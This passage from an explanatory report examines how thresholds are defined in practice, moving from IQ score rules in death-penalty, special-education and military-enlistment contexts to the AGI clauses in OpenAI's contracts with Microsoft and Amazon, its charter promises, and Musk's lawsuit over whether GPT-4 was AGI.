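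Alito's first method averages several scores into a composite and places it on the IQ scale by comparing it with other people's averages. Averages vary less than single scores, because people who do very badly on one test usually do somewhat better on another. Smith's average of 74.6 is therefore rarer than a single score of 74.6 and corresponds to a lower IQ. How much lower depends on how strongly his five tests correlate with one another, and nobody had given the courts those correlations. If the tests correlate at 0.8, Smith's composite is 72.3, which is below four of his five scores, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 69.8 to 74.8. Because that interval includes 70, a court applying Alito's own test could not reject the claim on the scores alone. If they correlate at 0.89, as children's scores at 12 and 18 did in the study that Neisser and colleagues reported, the composite is 73.4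 and the interval starts at 71.0, so the claim fails.

Roberts and Gorsuch joined Alito's dissent, except for the part that criticised how the lower courts handled Smith's scores. Clarence Thomas joined all of it and wrote separately that the Court should overrule *Atkins*. He thought the Eighth Amendment restricted only methods of punishment. English common law had spared people with far more severe disabilities, whose IQs the Court had earlier estimated at about 25.

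Alito and Sotomayor also disagreed about how courts should use clinical definitions. Sotomayor thought that courts should follow clinicians, who do not diagnose intellectual disability from IQ scores alone. Alito replied that clinicians had developed their criteria for other purposes, as their own associations admitted, and that without a firm rule about scores each case would become a battle of experts. Smith's trial supports him on the last point. But if there had been a firm rule for combining the scores, the experts would just have argued earlier, about norms, correlations and confidence levels.

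The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists the treatment of multiple scores as unresolved, and the Petrie-Flom Center's *Intellectual Disability, Geography, and a Life or Death Decision* (2026) notes that the dismissal leaves that question to the states. In Oklahoma, a single score of 76 or above on any test defeats the claim, so Smith's 78 would have ended his case there. Smith's lawyers, Keeton, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2025), describe Oklahoma in *Brief for Respondent* as the only state whose statute imposes such a rule.

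### The gap between IQ and achievement

When Smith was at school, IQ scores also helped to decide which American children had a learning disability. Under federal regulations of 1977, schools were to look for a "severe discrepancy" between a child's intellectual ability and achievement in a subject such as reading. The reasoning was that a bright child who couldn't read must have some specific difficulty, while a child with a low IQ who read badly was doing about as well as expected. States set their own formulas, commonly requiring a gap of one to two standard deviations (15 to 30 points), so a child could gain or lose a diagnosis by moving to another state.

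The gap between an IQ score and a reading score is less precise than either score, because it contains the errors of both. If the IQ test has a reliability of 0.95 and the reading test 0.90, the standard error of the gap is 15 × √(0.05 + 0.10), or 5.8 points. The 95 per cent interval for a gap of 20 points then runs from about 9 to 31.

A fixed gap also favours children with high IQs. Suppose IQ and reading scores correlate at 0.6. Children with an IQ of 130 then average 118 in reading. One who scores 110 has a 20-point gap, despite reading better than most children and only 8 points below the average for that IQ. Children with an IQ of 80 average 88, so one of them would have to score 60, which is 28 points below that average, to have the same gap. Some states adjusted their formulas for this, but many did not.

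The main problem, which better formulas could not fix, was that the gap between IQ and achievement did not identify the children who needed a different kind of help. Reading researchers found that poor readers with and without a gap had much the same trouble connecting letters with sounds, and benefited from much the same teaching. The rule also delayed help, since a six-year-old had to fall far behind before the gap was large enough to count.

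In 2004 Congress amended the special-education law so that school districts no longer had to consider whether a child had a severe discrepancy between IQ and achievement when identifying a learning disability. Regulations issued in 2006 barred states from requiring such a discrepancy and required them to let schools consider how a child responds to research-based teaching instead. Schools can still use the discrepancy where their state permits it.

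### The enlistment limits

Since 1980, Congress has also limited military recruitment by test score. Section 520 of Title 10 of the United States Code uses the Armed Forces Qualification Test, which covers vocabulary, reading, arithmetic and mathematics and closely resembles an IQ test. In any year, each service may take no more than 20 per cent of its recruits from people who score at or above the 10th percentile but below the 31st, roughly 81 to 93 on the IQ scale. Applicants who did not finish high school must reach the 31st percentile, although a service that is short of people may not reject someone solely for lacking a diploma.

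The Defense Department miscalibrated the enlistment test in 1976. For about four years, low scorers received inflated percentiles, and the services accepted several hundred thousand recruits who should have failed. After the department discovered the error, it recalibrated the test, and Congress wrote the limits into law.

The enlistment rule lasted partly because the services use the test to predict how recruits will do in training and at work, and can check those predictions against the records of very large numbers of recruits. When researchers checked the gap between IQ and achievement, they found that it largely failed to identify a distinct group of children. The services also share one test and one set of norms, so applicants and recruiters cannot choose a favourable version, while school districts chose among many tests and states among many formulas.

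Errors about individuals also matter less for the 20 per cent ceiling, because it applies to a whole year's recruits. Some recruits will be placed in the wrong band, but mistakes in opposite directions partly offset each other, so the total is not far off.

The minimum score for applicants without a diploma does apply to individuals, and it has survived too, probably less because it is accurate than because rejected applicants have little reason to sue. They have no right to join the army and can usually retake the test after a month. By contrast, parents who disagree with a school about a disability have a legal right to a hearing, and a prisoner facing execution has a strong reason to keep appealing for decades.

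The Defense Department runs the test and needs the recruits, which gives it a reason to want higher scores. In 2022, when the Army was struggling to find enough recruits, it opened a preparatory course for applicants who had scored too low and let them retake the test. Recruits can move out of the restricted band by learning to read and calculate better, as Congress wanted, or by only getting better at the test, and the percentile does not show which happened.

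## What did the AGI clauses in OpenAI's contracts say, and what became of them?

Congress tied its enlistment limits to a specific test, but OpenAI and Microsoft had no comparable test when they signed their first large agreement in 2019. They made Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI had built AGI, and until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had (Fortune, 2025).

### The 2019 agreement

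OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, but it soon needed more computing power than a nonprofit could easily pay for. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit that could raise money from investors while capping their returns. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, with an option on a second billion, in exchange for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. GeekWire reconstructed this history from more than 200 documents, many of them exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

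In the July 2019 announcement, which Willison quotes, OpenAI offered to license only "some of our pre-AGI technologies", so the licence would not cover AGI itself. Investors would earn their capped return, and the nonprofit would keep control of whatever came after. In 2023 the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined the board paying the investors, telling them "bye" and going back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity.

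The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a short item from The Verge, it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses almost the same definition, but refers to "systems" rather than "a system". Suppose OpenAI had one model that outperformed accountants, another that outperformed radiologists, and so on for most economically valuable work. Together they might meet the charter's definition, but the contract seems to require a single system that can do all of that work. The negotiators may not have intended the change to matter, but lawyers in a dispute over billions of dollars would have noticed it.

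In the July 2019 announcement, OpenAI gave the public another description of AGI, as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. A system with a world expert's command of physics, law and medicine would fit that description. It might still do only a small part of the work that employers pay for, since most jobs don't require a world expert and many require physical work.

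The Information reported in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* (2025) that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the AGI clause in 2019, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had told colleagues in early 2018 that he saw no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wanted the deal because he thought Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training AI models. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected to make far more from selling cloud computing than from the capped return. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's technology soon and didn't expect AGI to cut off its access, so it probably had little reason to negotiate over the clause's wording.

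Microsoft did bargain for another protection, a veto over major decisions, including any change to OpenAI's structure. Such decisions needed the approval of investors who had put in more than half of the money, and Microsoft had put in 85 per cent. The veto gave Microsoft no say over whether OpenAI had reached AGI, but it became valuable six years later, when OpenAI wanted to restructure.

### Sufficient AGI

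Microsoft agreed to invest up to another $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. In 2023 the companies added a second test to their contract, which they called "sufficient AGI". OpenAI would meet it with a system able to generate about $100 billion in profits.

The Information disclosed the $100 billion figure in December 2024, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison quotes its explanation that this was roughly the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, Microsoft among them, were entitled to receive. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a similar sum, $92 billion, as the target for its return. The companies may have calculated the two figures differently, but they are close enough to suggest that the test was there to let Microsoft keep its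 rights until OpenAI could pay it in full.

That is a reasonable thing for an investor to ask for, but as an operational definition of AGI it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular chatbot that does nothing remarkable. A system that outperforms people at nearly everything might earn very little if three rivals had equally good systems and competition pushed the price down to the cost of running them.

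The test set a sum of money, but it required only the ability to make that much profit. An auditor can check only the profit a company has already made. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was losing money when the figure came out and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029, so any earlier claim to have met the test would have rested on a forecast. Suppose OpenAI had projected profits of $11 billion a year for ten years, or $110 billion in total. Microsoft's accountants might have assumed that a competitor would take a fifth of that, leaving $88 billion. Neither forecast is absurd, but only the first would meet the test.

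Wired reported in 2025 that OpenAI's board could declare AGI in the charter's sense on its own, but that a claim of sufficient AGI needed Microsoft's agreement, and that Microsoft could not unreasonably dispute the claim. If the companies had gone to court over the two forecasts, the judge would have had to decide whether Microsoft's doubts were reasonable, but not whether the system was AGI. Judges often decide whether a party acted reasonably, though they take a long time to do it.

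The contract was secret, and reports of it differ. The Decoder describes the $100 billion as an addition to the charter's definition, so a system would have to outperform people at most valuable work and also earn that amount. Wired describes the two tests as separate. The Decoder also relays a source's claim that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it counted as AGI. But a 2025 follow-up in The Information described a declaration by OpenAI's board as the only event that could end Microsoft's access before 2030. The sources may have been describing different clauses, but investors in either company still had to guess what the trigger would do.

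### The 2025 negotiations

By 2025 AGI no longer seemed like a fantasy, and Microsoft, which had built Copilot and other products on OpenAI's models, feared that OpenAI's board would declare AGI early. The two companies' chief executives also disagreed about how to recognise it. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary from early 2026, Microsoft's Satya Nadella had dismissed claims of AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking" and proposed watching for the world economy to grow at 10 per cent a year. The world economy has never grown that fast, so under Nadella's test Microsoft would have kept its rights for a long time. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed.

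Wired reported in June 2025 that an unpublished research paper by OpenAI staff had also complicated the talks with Microsoft. The paper, "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities", set out a scale for classifying AI systems. The likely reason, though this is inference, is that publishing the scale would have weakened OpenAI's bargaining position. A board that can declare AGI whenever it judges the time right has more bargaining power if nobody knows exactly how it will judge, and Microsoft could have held OpenAI to a published scale. If OpenAI's researchers had placed its best model on the second level of five, for example, Microsoft could have quoted them against any declaration made soon afterwards. Publishing criteria helps scientists because others can check and improve them, but in a contract dispute it can give the other side evidence.

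In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. It planned to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A Microsoft executive, Michael Wetter, later testified that Microsoft's approval rights from 2019 covered this change. Microsoft could therefore hurt OpenAI by refusing to approve the restructuring, just as OpenAI could hurt Microsoft by declaring AGI. The companies signed a memorandum of understanding on 11 September 2025, gave themselves 45 days to settle the details, and announced a new agreement on 28 October.

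### The expert panel

In the new agreement Microsoft approved the restructuring and received about 27 per cent of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. The AGI clause survived, but OpenAI gave up the right to decide alone that it had achieved AGI. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any such declaration. OpenAI (2025) also listed what would happen to Microsoft's rights after verification. Some of those rights now had end dates that did not depend on AGI.

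| Microsoft's right | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology | At AGI |
| Exclusive sale of programmers' access to the models, through Microsoft's Azure cloud | At AGI |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | When the panel verified AGI |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Use of OpenAI's models and products, including any built after AGI | After 2032 |

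The dates made the clause much less risky for Microsoft. Under the 2019 terms, a declaration in 2027 could have ended Microsoft's access to the models its products ran on. Under the new terms, Microsoft would have kept those models until the end of 2032 whatever the panel found, and a finding at the end of 2027 would have ended its access to research methods three years early.

A lot of money still depended on the panel's decision. Reuters puts the revenue share at about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, and it was to continue until AGI. If OpenAI took in, say, $50 billion a year, the panel's approval would have saved it $10 billion a year, and six months of deliberation would have cost it $5 billion. The companies also agreed to spread the payments over a longer period.

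An expert panel settles who decides and makes a self-serving declaration much harder. It doesn't make the condition any clearer, because the experts would have had to apply a definition that the companies had not published with the new terms. The companies also had not published the panel's size, who would choose its members, how long it could take, or whether the losing side could appeal. As far as anyone outside the two companies knows, the panel never had a declaration to verify.

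The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it guarded against a premature declaration but not a late one. OpenAI stood to save a fifth of its revenue by declaring AGI, so in 2025 a premature declaration may have looked like the only danger. But the agreement also gave OpenAI a small reason to wait. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which the earlier terms had restricted. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which the companies had set well above what the leading models of the day needed. Declaring AGI would have lifted those limits for Microsoft, a competitor.

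The published terms also set slightly different end points for three provisions. Microsoft had its exclusive rights "until" AGI, the limits on computing power applied until OpenAI declared it, and the revenue share ran until the panel verified it. If OpenAI had declared AGI in March and the panel had agreed in September, the limits would have ended in March and the revenue share in September. It is unclear from the summary whether the exclusive rights would have ended on one of those dates or earlier, when the system first met the definition. The full contract may well be precise about this. Tying every right to the same dated event, such as the day the panel delivers its finding, would avoid the problem.

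Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that the company had built AGI, and Microsoft's rights did not change. The remark evidently did not count as a declaration, and it would have been odd if it had. But it shows why a clause that depends on one party's declaration should specify who must sign it and where they must send it.

### Amazon's $35 billion

In February 2026, another very large contract seemed about to include an AGI clause. Sharma's Reuters story, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*, cited a report by The Information that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once. A further $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing an initial public offering (IPO). The companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not verify the report.

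They announced the deal two days later, on 27 February. GeekWire reviewed the documents filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission and found that the second instalment did depend on a milestone. Amazon could buy the remaining shares at any time, but an IPO or a "Mandatory Funding Event" would oblige it to buy them. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, the definition of which is redacted in the public version.

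The Verge and others guessed that the hidden milestone was AGI, but GeekWire took a remark by Altman as a sign that it was not. Altman told CNBC on the day of the announcement, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." According to Reuters, he said this was because AGI was now a "near-term thing".

Altman ruled out deals that end at AGI, as Microsoft's exclusive rights would have. Under the condition The Information had reported, AGI would instead have triggered an obligation to pay. Someone could agree to that kind of milestone and still truthfully make Altman's remark. So the filing shows that a milestone existed, but the only evidence that it concerned AGI is a report about a draft.

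Whatever the milestone was, the Amazon contract set out deadlines and remedies in detail that the published Microsoft terms lack. After an IPO, Amazon would have to pay within four weeks of OpenAI's notice or five business days of the public filing, whichever ended later. The commitment would lapse on 31 December 2028 if neither the IPO nor the milestone had happened, and it would also lapse if a separate collaboration agreement between the companies ended. Either side could ask a court to order the other to perform, damages could not exceed the amount still unpaid, and both sides waived a jury trial. Amazon could also choose to pay early, so the parties could complete the investment without settling whether the milestone had occurred.

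OpenAI and Microsoft addressed the deal's effect on the older clause in a joint statement the same day. "AGI definition and processes are unchanged," they wrote, and Microsoft would keep receiving its share of OpenAI's revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other cloud companies. They did not give the definition. The charter's wording was public and the $100 billion profit test had been reported, but readers could not tell from the statement whether that test still applied after the changes of October 2025.

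### The end of the clause

Two months later the companies changed the terms again. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that it would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but with a new limit on the total. Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032 but lost its exclusive rights, and it stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI became free to sell all its products through any cloud company. The limit on OpenAI's payments is $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. At 20 per cent, that is Microsoft's share of $190 billion in revenue.

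The term "AGI" does not appear in the announcement. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Verge came to the same conclusion. That inference was sound for the revenue share. The exclusive rights could no longer end at AGI either, because Microsoft had already given them up. But the October terms had also tied access to OpenAI's research methods to the panel's verdict, and the companies mentioned neither the methods nor the panel in April. That part of the clause could have remained in effect for another four months without anyone outside the companies knowing.

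The companies said they wanted to simplify the partnership and to have flexibility and certainty. Any other motive is an inference. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) suggested that both were trying to get ahead of possible obstacles, to be clearer about the money and to be free to make deals with others. Another possible motive is the share sale that OpenAI was preparing. Reuters had pointed out a few weeks earlier that losing or keeping the revenue share would make a big difference to OpenAI's finances ahead of the sale. Investors can value a payment that ends in 2030 much more easily than one that ends when a panel of unnamed experts agrees with a declaration that the company may or may not make.

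Certainty is a stronger reason than it sounds, because the clause should have been hard to buy out. Suppose OpenAI expects to pay Microsoft $10 billion a year for five years, but the payments stop if the panel verifies AGI at the end of the second year. Microsoft then gets $20 billion if AGI is verified and $50 billion if it is not. If OpenAI puts the chance of verification at 80 per cent, it expects to pay 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = $26 billion. If Microsoft puts the chance at 20 per cent, it expects to receive 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = $44 billion. OpenAI would therefore offer a fixed total of at most $26 billion to be rid of the clause, and Microsoft would accept no less than $44 billion.

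These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about the odds are usually happy to leave a bet in place, since each side expects to win it. If Altman and Nadella believed what they said in public, they disagreed in this way. For both companies to prefer fixed terms, either the uncertainty itself must have hurt them or other parts of the package must have compensated them for giving up the bet. For instance, OpenAI gained the freedom to use other clouds, and Microsoft no longer had to pay OpenAI anything. The announcement doesn't show how much each of these mattered.

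### "Welcome to the AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, about four months after the amendment, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He closed with the words quoted in the title of Fried (2026), *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, more plainly, "I think we're there." Brockman added that he would leave readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified as AGI.

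They would have had to choose a definition first. Constantin reported that OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. Franzen (2026), covering the same launch for VentureBeat in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the charter's wording about economically valuable work. A model could easily meet one of these definitions and not the other, as in Aguilera Briones's comparison of definitions.

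A reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account from The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). This is the clearest public confirmation that the whole clause was gone, including anything that might have remained of the panel and the research methods.

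Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term, and that OpenAI had nothing to lose by using it as one. That was true by September, but it had not been true for long. Under the terms in force until April, if OpenAI had formally called Astra AGI, the claim would have gone to the expert panel, and a fifth of OpenAI's revenue would have depended on the verdict. If OpenAI had formally said Astra was not AGI, Microsoft could have quoted that statement the next time OpenAI wanted to declare AGI. Brockman could be relaxed about the word because neither answer could hurt the company any longer.

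## How is "AGI" used in charters, lawsuits and statutes?

In September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept", which describes how most documents use the term. They name AGI as something to pursue, share or prepare for, and nobody has to decide whether it exists. Similarly, a charity set up to relieve poverty can open a soup kitchen without defining poverty. But if it promises a grant to every poor household in town and a family it turned down complains, it needs a definition or someone to decide whether the family is poor.

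### OpenAI's mission

OpenAI's founders did not mention AGI when they incorporated the nonprofit in December 2015. The certificate of incorporation, which OpenAI (2025) quotes in a court filing, gave the nonprofit's purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". AGI entered the mission with the 2018 charter. In 2024, OpenAI cut the mission statement in the nonprofit's tax filings from several sentences to one, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the cut removed any mention of safety.

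OpenAI kept its mission when it restructured in October 2025, turning its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions for not objecting. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must have the same mission as the nonprofit. Its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions.

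This gives the mission some legal force without turning AGI into a trigger. A director deciding whether to release a model has to ask whether the release serves the mission, not whether the model is AGI. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) refers to "AI and of AGI" together in two places, once for the safety information that a senior director must receive and once for the protection of teenagers. In those places, this wording avoids the possible objection that a mission about AGI does not cover lesser systems. The memorandum does not define AGI, and these duties do not require a definition because they are the same for both kinds of system.

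The nonprofit's safety committee can also halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring. But OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell which decisions the committee controls.

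### The promise to stop competing

One promise in OpenAI's 2018 charter depends on AGI. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for precautions. It suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a "typical triggering condition".

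Someone would have to make at least five judgements before OpenAI acted on this promise:

| Wording in the charter | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| "value-aligned, safety-conscious" | Whether the rival's aims and precautions are good enough |
| "AGI" | Whether the rival's systems would outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| "comes close" | How likely the rival is to succeed, and how soon |
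| "before we do" | Whether OpenAI is further from AGI than the rival |
| "stop competing" and "start assisting" | Which products and research to halt, and what help to give |

The charter doesn't specify who would make any of these judgments. By default they would fall to OpenAI's board, which knows far more about OpenAI's progress than about a rival's unreleased models. The board would also be deciding whether to give up much of the company's business. The rival knows more about its own models, but it could gain a great deal by exaggerating its progress.

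The two-year condition is less exact than its number makes it look, because applying it can require forecasting AGI to within one percentage point, which nobody can do. Suppose a forecaster thinks a rival has a 30 per cent chance of building AGI this year and, if it fails, a 30 per cent chance next year. The chance over both years is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51 per cent, which is better than even, so OpenAI should stop. At 29 per cent a year, the chance is 49.6 per cent and OpenAI can carry on. The outcome would not show which forecast was right either, because a project with a 51 per cent chance of success fails almost half the time.

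The example condition can also conflict with the words "before we do". If a rival has a 55 per cent chance of success within two years and OpenAI has a 70 per cent chance, the rival meets the condition but will probably not be first. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman suggested at the Astra launch, no rival can build it first and the promise has lapsed.

OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements" with the rival, so the two companies would have to negotiate just when they had the most at stake. Courts are also generally reluctant to enforce a promise to agree later. The 2018 statement of intent was unusual and probably sincere, but a rival could not have relied on it.

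### Does the promise still stand?

OpenAI published a new statement of principles on 26 April 2026, the day before it announced the terms that removed AGI from its revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated that the mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but mentioned neither the charter nor the promise to stop and assist. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further", which a company could do without ceasing to compete.

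In *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer rival. That may be a good guess about what OpenAI would do, but it goes further than the documents support. Altman did not withdraw the charter, which was still on OpenAI's website two months later. The new principles also include his promise to be open about when and why OpenAI's operating principles change, and silently dropping a commitment would go against that promise.

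The undertakings to the attorneys general are another reason to think that the promise survives. The company's commitments listed in Delaware's announcement include "using the principles in the 'OpenAI Charter'" to carry out the mission. Not For Private Gain takes this to include the promise to stop and assist. In September 2026 it asked OpenAI to confirm that it was still committed to that promise and to describe how it would act.

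California's wording is weaker. The company agreed to "publish" the charter, which "describes the principles" it will use, and OpenAI could argue that this only obliges it to keep a web page online. The memorandum also identifies the charter by its web address, without a date or a copy of the text. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before changing the mission in the company's certificate of incorporation, but that rule does not mention the charter. If OpenAI deleted the promise from the charter, California would have to argue that the agreement covered the charter as it stood in October 2025.

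Unlike the charter, the memorandum provides a place to take a dispute, since the attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The judge would then face all five questions in the table, with no more guidance on any of them than OpenAI's board has.

### Safety documents without AGI

Leading laboratories have mostly tied their safety duties to narrower conditions than AGI. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to stop developing a model that reaches a "critical" level of ability in biological and chemical research, hacking or AI research. OpenAI paused some work on Astra in 2026 when the model approached that level in hacking. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, also attached safeguards to particular dangerous abilities. Each company still judged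 its own models, but its staff could at least test for a specific ability, such as breaking into a computer.

In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that the rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, whereas in 2018 OpenAI had promised to give up the race on its own.

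They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. A laboratory can calculate the score quickly, but the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the limit.

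### Musk's claim about GPT-4

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, alleging mainly that it had broken a founding agreement to develop AGI openly and for the benefit of humanity. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) also asked the court to declare that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was already AGI. That ruling would have put GPT-4 outside Microsoft's licence, which covered only pre-AGI technology. He sought the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project that he described from press reports.

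Musk relied mostly on GPT-4's exam results. It had scored in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal section of the GRE, and had got 77 per cent on an advanced sommelier exam. He also cited Microsoft's own researchers, who thought it reasonable to view GPT-4 as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. That view was awkward for Microsoft, but the word "incomplete" limits how much it supports Musk's claim.

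Musk's argument depends on a loose description of AGI. He described it as a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human", and wrote that GPT-4 outdid people "on a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". Microsoft's contract, which was still secret at the time, required a system to outdo people at *most* such work. A model that outdid people at 200 of 1,000 kinds of paid task would do so on a wide variety of tasks, but far fewer than most.

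Exams are also weak evidence of the ability to do a job. A person who passes the bar exam usually has many other abilities a lawyer needs, such as keeping track of a case for months. Nobody had shown that the same was true of a language model. The percentiles ranked GPT-4 against human candidates, but they didn't show that its scores meant the same thing as theirs.

Musk accepted that the licence left it to the nonprofit's board to decide whether AGI had been reached. But the board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within days, and most of the directors had then left. Musk alleged that Altman had picked their replacements with Microsoft's approval and that they lacked expertise in AI. He argued that this board would have "every reason to delay ever making a finding" of AGI.

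This was a plausible account of the board's incentives at the time. According to Musk, Microsoft had paid only a fraction of the $10 billion it had promised, and OpenAI relied on Microsoft's computers. But by 2025, Microsoft was worried that the board would declare AGI too early. A decider's interests can reverse in little more than a year, so it is risky to assume they will favor the right decision.

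Even if the board was biased, the court could have told OpenAI to find an impartial decision-maker rather than take over the board's job. OpenAI and Microsoft made a similar arrangement for themselves in October 2025, when they agreed on an expert panel. Musk asked the judge to make the finding directly, though Musk was not a party to the contract in question.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first replied outside court to the claim that GPT-4 was AGI. Axios' *Memos* (2024) quotes a message to staff in which Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, gave two reasons why it was not. The first was that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs, but the ratio of work done by people to work done by GPT-4 "remains staggeringly high". The second was that an AGI would be a highly autonomous system able to find new solutions to longstanding problems, and GPT-4 could not do this.

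Kwon was probably right about GPT-4, but neither reason quite matches the charter's definition. The first depends on how much people use a system, rather than how well it performs, which is what the definition covers. A model that outperformed everyone at everything would fail Kwon's test on the day of its release because nobody would be using it for work yet. The second adds a requirement to solve longstanding problems in a field. Most human workers would not meet that requirement, and an accountant can be excellent without meeting it.

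Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lawyers called Musk's lawsuit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a March 2024 court filing. Musk later took the dispute to a federal court in Oakland. In its answer and counterclaims there, filed in April 2025, OpenAI described GPT-4 as a breakthrough "on the path to AGI", which implies that AGI had not yet been achieved.

The same filing describes AGI in two ways. In the first paragraph, it is AI "with the ability to outperform humans", which, taken literally, includes a chess program. In the twentieth, it is "highly advanced" systems that are "generally smarter than humans" and can outperform them at most economically valuable work. The charter instead requires systems to be highly *autonomous* and does not mention being smarter. These differences caused no problems because OpenAI was recounting the history of its mission, but they might have in a dispute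 over a licence.

### A verdict about a deadline

The case went to trial in spring 2026, and by then it was about broken promises. The Information reported that AGI was hardly discussed, though it was central to OpenAI's mission. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. She said the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

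On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reports that the deadline was three years and that the jurors did not rule on the merits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they therefore did not decide whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach the trust. The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims. DW reports that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

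No court has therefore decided whether GPT-4 was AGI, or what the term means in a contract. This trial might not have produced an answer even if Musk had sued in time. Jurors can decide whether a charity has kept its promises about a technology without deciding whether the technology exists, just as they could find that a cancer charity had misused donations even though no one has found a cure. Whether a particular model was AGI had mattered only to the part of the dispute about Microsoft's licence, and the companies had rewritten the licence's terms three weeks before the verdict.

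### A Pentagon committee on AGI

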